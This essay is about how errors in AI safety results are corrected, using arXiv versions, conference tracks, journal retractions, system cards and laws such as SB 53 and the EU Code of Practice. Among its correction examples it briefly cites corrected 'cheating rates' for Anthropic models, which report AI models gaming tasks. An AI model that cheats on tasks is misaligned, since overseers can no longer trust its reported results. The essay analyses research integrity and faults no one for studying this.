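A team that finds an error in its own safety result can usually decide whether to tell anyone, because few rules require a correction. What readers see depends mostly on where the result first appeared.

| Where the result appeared | Who can act | What readers see | What happens to the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | The authors, and arXiv's staff for breaches of its policies | The newest version, with a list of earlier ones | Stays public, even after a withdrawal |
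| Large machine-learning conference | Usually only the authors | The accepted paper, sometimes with public comments | Stays up unchanged |
| Journal | The editor or publisher, with or without the authors | A separate notice linked to the paper | Usually stays up with a label |
| System card | The company | Whatever changes the company mentions | Often replaced at the same address |
| Blog or forum post | The author | The edited post, with a note if the author adds one | Often overwritten |

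### Two versions of Larsen's paper

It can be hard to tell what changed between two arXiv versions of a paper, and why, as with Larsen's paper on unstable refusals. Larsen posted the first version in December 2025, and a revised version had replaced it by October 2026.

| | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated source of the prompts | BeaverTails | AdvBench (491 prompts) and HarmBench (385) |
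| Test statistic for the effect of temperature | 133.15 | 396.81 |
| Agreement between the two judges | 91.7% in the abstract, 89.0% in the body | 89.1% in both |
| Attempts per prompt advised in the abstract | At least three | One at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, ten across several |

The most important change is the source of the prompts. Either Larsen reran the experiment on different prompts, or the first version named the wrong dataset. Readers cannot tell which from the new version, because it has no list of changes and does not mention an earlier version. The old results may stand if only the name was wrong, but if the experiment is new, anyone who cited them should check whether they still hold. BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers that people labelled for harm, now appears only as related work and as an example of a dataset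 on which the results might differ.

The change in the test statistic is also hard to interpret. The Friedman test ranks the four temperatures by stability within each prompt and checks whether the rankings are more consistent than chance would produce. Its statistic, *χ*², grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. Kendall's *W* removes the influence of the amount of data:

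$$W=\frac{\chi^2}{N(k-1)}$$

Here *k* is the number of temperatures and *N* the number of rankings. Larsen now reports a *W* of 0.038, which fits 3,504 rankings, one for each of 876 prompts on each of four models. If the old statistic came from 876 prompts on a single model, its *W* was 0.051, and the measured effect of temperature is now somewhat smaller. If it came from all 3,504 rankings, its *W* was 0.013, and the effect has tripled. The effect is statistically significant in every case, but a reader can't tell whether the correction raised or lowered the estimate.

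The new text is inconsistent in places. The abstract advises against "a single flat threshold" for the number of attempts, but the conclusion still recommends at least three. The share of prompts that a single attempt misclassifies is 7.5% in one passage and 7.6% in another. The unstable prompts in three topics (copyright, hacking and misinformation) total 132, but the highest share reported for any model, 14.3% of 876 prompts, is only 125. This could happen if some prompts count under two topics, or if the numbers come from different analyses. A list of changes would at least show which figures Larsen had recalculated.

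The revision improved the paper by removing the contradiction about the judges and giving advice on temperature that fits the data better. arXiv provides a comments field for explaining a new version but does not require authors to use it. An arXiv link without a version number leads to the newest version, so readers who follow an early 2026 paper's citation of Larsen for the three-attempt rule now find an abstract that argues against that rule. Citing the version number avoids this problem.

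### Conferences, companies and blogs

Conferences publish much of the most influential research in machine learning, but the largest ones are worse equipped than arXiv to correct it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that these conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no established way for authors to add an erratum. Nobody can force authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and voluntary withdrawals are rare even when the authors admit a mistake. One major conference, ICLR, allows public comments on papers, but few people read them and no independent expert checks them.

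Critics therefore publish elsewhere or stay silent. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that a new training method had looked good only because its developers had tuned the competing method badly. He reported this on Twitter and never wrote it up, because he thought the field would not value such a paper. In another of their examples, a formula that OpenAI researchers had presented as exact turned out to be only an upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check how this affects the original studies.

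They also point out that a critique in the online journal Distill has only 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticizes. That is weak evidence that readers miss corrections, since almost any paper has few citations compared with a famous one. A better example is Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. The paper that introduced it has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments on several websites until other researchers did so in a 2023 paper.

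System cards have no outside editor. An editor would probably have noticed that Anthropic still praises the wrong model in the text under its corrected cheating rates. A change log at the front of a system card would also help, particularly if it linked to the earlier file, because when a company replaces a document at the same address, readers have to rely on a web archive having kept a copy.

Blog authors can correct a post within minutes, but they can just as easily change it without telling anyone. The note that Redwood Research added to its first post about the injury classifier is important because old links and search results lead readers to that post. A correction made only in a later post mainly reaches people who already follow the blog.

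### What a journal adds

COPE asks journal editors to publish retraction notices promptly, make them free to read, link them to the retracted paper, and state who is retracting it and why. NISO also recommends that the word "retracted" appear in the paper's title wherever databases list it. Journals can publish an expression of concern to warn readers about a possible problem while the editors examine it.

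In June 2026, *Science* published an editorial expression of concern about a well-known 2024 study, which had found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors learned some of the published values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They found that their analysis had not applied the participant exclusion rules as the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the data. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original in direction, significance and approximate size.

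Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the authors had told the journal about the problem only the month before. One of them, Thomas Costello, said that no finding would change but declined to give details during the review. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments. Those experiments support the conclusion better than the authors' new analysis does because they used new participants, but they cannot confirm the paper's exact numbers.

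Larsen and the *Science* authors both changed published figures, but *Science* told readers why and when, and it is having someone other than the authors check the new analysis. The disadvantage is delay, because readers of *Science* knew only that some of the old numbers were wrong, while Larsen's readers could see the new ones at once. Some people also didn't wait for the check. The headline of Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (13 June 2026) presented the matter as a false alarm, which was the authors' view but not yet the journal's.

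A journal can also act when an author does not cooperate. In 2026 a journal of the American Psychological Association retracted a survey study of generative AI and people's confidence in their work, five months after publishing it. According to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026), the study's only author had refused to share the data with the editors. Readers have no good reason to rely on a result that nobody is allowed to check, so the editors did not need to prove the findings false. Readers cannot check many ASRs in system cards either, because companies rarely publish the responses behind them and no editor can ask to see them.

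Formal notices also reach other publications automatically. PsyPost (2026), a psychology news site, runs a program that checks its archive daily against two databases of notices, Retraction Watch and Crossref, and alerts readers when a study the site covered has been retracted or flagged. Such a program would not reliably catch corrections to an ASR reported from a preprint or a system card, because a new version or an edited table does not normally produce a notice in these databases.

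### Whether readers notice a retraction

A retraction reduces citations but does not stop them. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) trace the citations of a paper on soy labels and taste by the food researcher Brian Wansink, which a journal retracted in April 2017. Of its 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction, or about two a year. They also asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on the subject, and it recommended this paper as the most relevant without mentioning the retraction. They asked only one question, once, so the result shows that the error can happen but not how often.

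The 19 citations don't show how much difference the retraction made, because most papers receive fewer citations as they age. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar papers that were not retracted. Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray made this comparison for biomedical research in 2012 and estimated that a retraction cut a paper's yearly citations by about 65%. The remaining citations can still mislead readers if they don't mention the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages that cited a biomedical paper after its retraction, and found that only about 5% acknowledged the retraction.

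These figures come from a field with formal notices and databases that collect them. A quiet change to a preprint probably has a much smaller effect on what people cite. That effect would be hard to measure, because many such changes have no public notice to mark where counting should start.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main machine-learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit papers that challenge published work, including their own, and reviewers would judge them by separate criteria. A submission would have to be rigorous, constructive and important to the field, and address a central claim of the original paper. The original authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

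One objection they considered is that important critiques already appear in the main programme. They reply that reviewers often don't care about the paper under criticism, and that some have ties to its authors. Another is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, perhaps even organised campaigns against highly cited authors. The review criteria and the right of reply are meant to prevent this, but nobody has tested whether they would. The risk is greater in AI safety than in most of machine learning, because companies compete on safety claims and could use the track against one another.

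The third objection is that refutations can be wrong. Critics of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence for image classifiers, reported that it was not robust, then had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. A track would therefore need a way to correct its own papers, and the proposed solution is careful review, possibly in several rounds.

The evidence for the proposal is mostly anecdotal, as its authors acknowledge, and several of them have written critiques of the kind the track would publish. Still, their account of what conferences lack is easy to verify from the conferences' rules. The track would suit cases like the broken image classifier that Carlini examined, where a central claim failed. It would do little for ordinary corrections, such as a changed test statistic or a wrongly named dataset, because reviewers are supposed to reject submissions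 about minor details. For those corrections, authors need a way to attach an erratum in a few minutes.

### An epistemic code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code with eight principles, one of which covers corrections. To meet it fully, a team needs a stated errata policy and a public issue tracker, a web page where anyone can report an error and see the response. A related measure is to publish a hash of each important file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers can then detect an unannounced edit, but the hash doesn't show what changed or whether the change was justified.

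Navaie scored eight influential papers, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report, from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight scored zero on the principle that includes corrections. That principle also covers reporting negative results and conflicts of interest, so the zeros do not show exactly what was missing. Navaie chose the papers by hand, and a second person scored only three of them. In a separate pilot, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. The confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check reaches 28%, so outside checks could still be fairly common in the field.

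An obvious objection to the code is that documentation, outside verification and answering complaints all take time. Navaie accepts that a company that adopts the code alone would fall behind competitors that don't. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences, funders and regulators impose the requirements on everyone, and that funders reserve perhaps 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. Researchers doing exploratory work would only need to label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a list of uncertainties, while a claim that supports the release of a model would have to meet all eight principles.

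This scaling also addresses the worry that strict rules would discourage people from sharing early results. The worry is reasonable, because a team that publishes every correction can look less reliable than one that publishes none. Failure-First, for example, may look unusually error-prone partly because it documented its mistakes. If readers trust authors less after each correction, teams will learn to keep quiet or wait until they are certain. An errata policy that covers only obvious factual errors and allows a one-line fix should deter few people.

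A rival could abuse an issue tracker by filing dozens of complaints to make a result look doubtful. A team could require each complaint to identify the disputed figure and include evidence, and then answer it publicly. Answering complaints would still take some time, but a complaint that identifies a real error saves much more time for everyone who would otherwise have relied on the result.

### Keeping the old figure visible

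A much easier norm is to print the old figure next to the new one, with the date and reason for the correction. A corrected entry for Claude Opus 4 could read "19% (5% before September 2025, because of an error in the original figure)". Someone who remembers the 5%, or finds it in another paper, can then see that it is out of date instead of having to guess which figure is correct.

If a corrected paper still shows the old value in its table, people or programs may copy the wrong number. Putting the old value in a footnote reduces that risk. Authors may also be embarrassed to display a mistake permanently. But arXiv keeps the earlier version public, and other websites will often have repeated the old figure, so removing it from the newest version mostly hides the explanation for the change.

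### What the law requires

No general law requires researchers to correct a safety paper. Developers of the most capable models do have duties, but only for a narrower set of statements.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a duty to correct. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, explaining among other things why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include serious incidents, significant changes to the model, and new findings that cast doubt on the evaluations or show that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. For their most capable models, developers must also provide an update at least every six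 months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a version number, a date, and a log of what changed and why.

A developer therefore has to update its report for a wrong ASR only if its argument for acceptable risk depends on that ASR. If it justified a release by reporting that attacks for help with biological weapons succeed 1% of the time, and the rate turned out to be 20% under a better judge, it would clearly have to update the report. An error in a general jailbreak score might not affect the argument. The change log goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary of the report. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and it lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

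Navaie's table comparing the eight principles with the Code lists articles of the AI Act rather than provisions of the Code, so it is not a reliable guide to what the Code requires. The Code's change log is close to what Navaie proposes, except that the public cannot see it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not expressly require corrections, but it prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

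An honest mistake in a system card would normally fall under this exemption. The law does not specify what happens if the developer later discovers the mistake and leaves the figure online, but repeating the figure in a new document would be hard to defend as good faith. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Most published ASRs concern ordinary harmful requests, so they are probably not statements about catastrophic risk.

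New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the governor's signing announcement, the state attorney general can sue large developers that fail to submit required reports or make false statements. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act applies to developers, so a university group or a small evaluation project that publishes a wrong attack success rate has no duty under either law.

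### Choosing between a note, a new version and a retraction

Since the law leaves most cases to the authors, they must decide how much to change. A simple test is to replace the old figure with the corrected one and reread the document.

If every other sentence in the paper is still true after a figure is corrected, a note next to the figure is enough, because readers can make the substitution themselves. If other sentences become false, the authors should publish a new version with rewritten text and a list of changes at the start, because few readers will work out all the consequences from a note. If the main claim no longer holds and the data support no other claim in its place, they should retract the paper. They can also retract a single finding and keep the rest.

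The same test covers non-numerical errors, such as a wrongly named dataset. It does not apply when a re-test gives a different ASR by chance, although a link to the re-test would be useful. When the authors know that something is wrong but not yet how much it matters, they can post a warning in the meantime, as *Science* did.

| Result | Effect of the substitution | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | The estimate falls by about a sixth, well within its uncertainty | Note |
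| Anthropic's cheating rates | The order of the two models reverses and the text below the table becomes false | New version |
| Larsen's paper | The source of the prompts and the main advice change | New version with a list of changes |
| Failure-First's harmful side effect | The effect disappears, but other results remain | Retraction of that finding |
| The image classifier that Carlini broke | Accuracy under attack falls to 0% | Retraction |

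The rule is stricter than COPE's guidance in that it calls for a new version whenever a correction makes other sentences false, even if the main conclusion still holds. Publishing a new version would be burdensome for a printed journal but takes little effort on arXiv or a company's website. Some journals do something similar for serious honest errors, retracting the paper and publishing a corrected replacement at the same time.

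The Scots Gaelic study is harder to classify because nobody has a figure to replace its 43%. Its authors could still correct the abstract's overstated claim about "actionable items" in a new version without running new tests.
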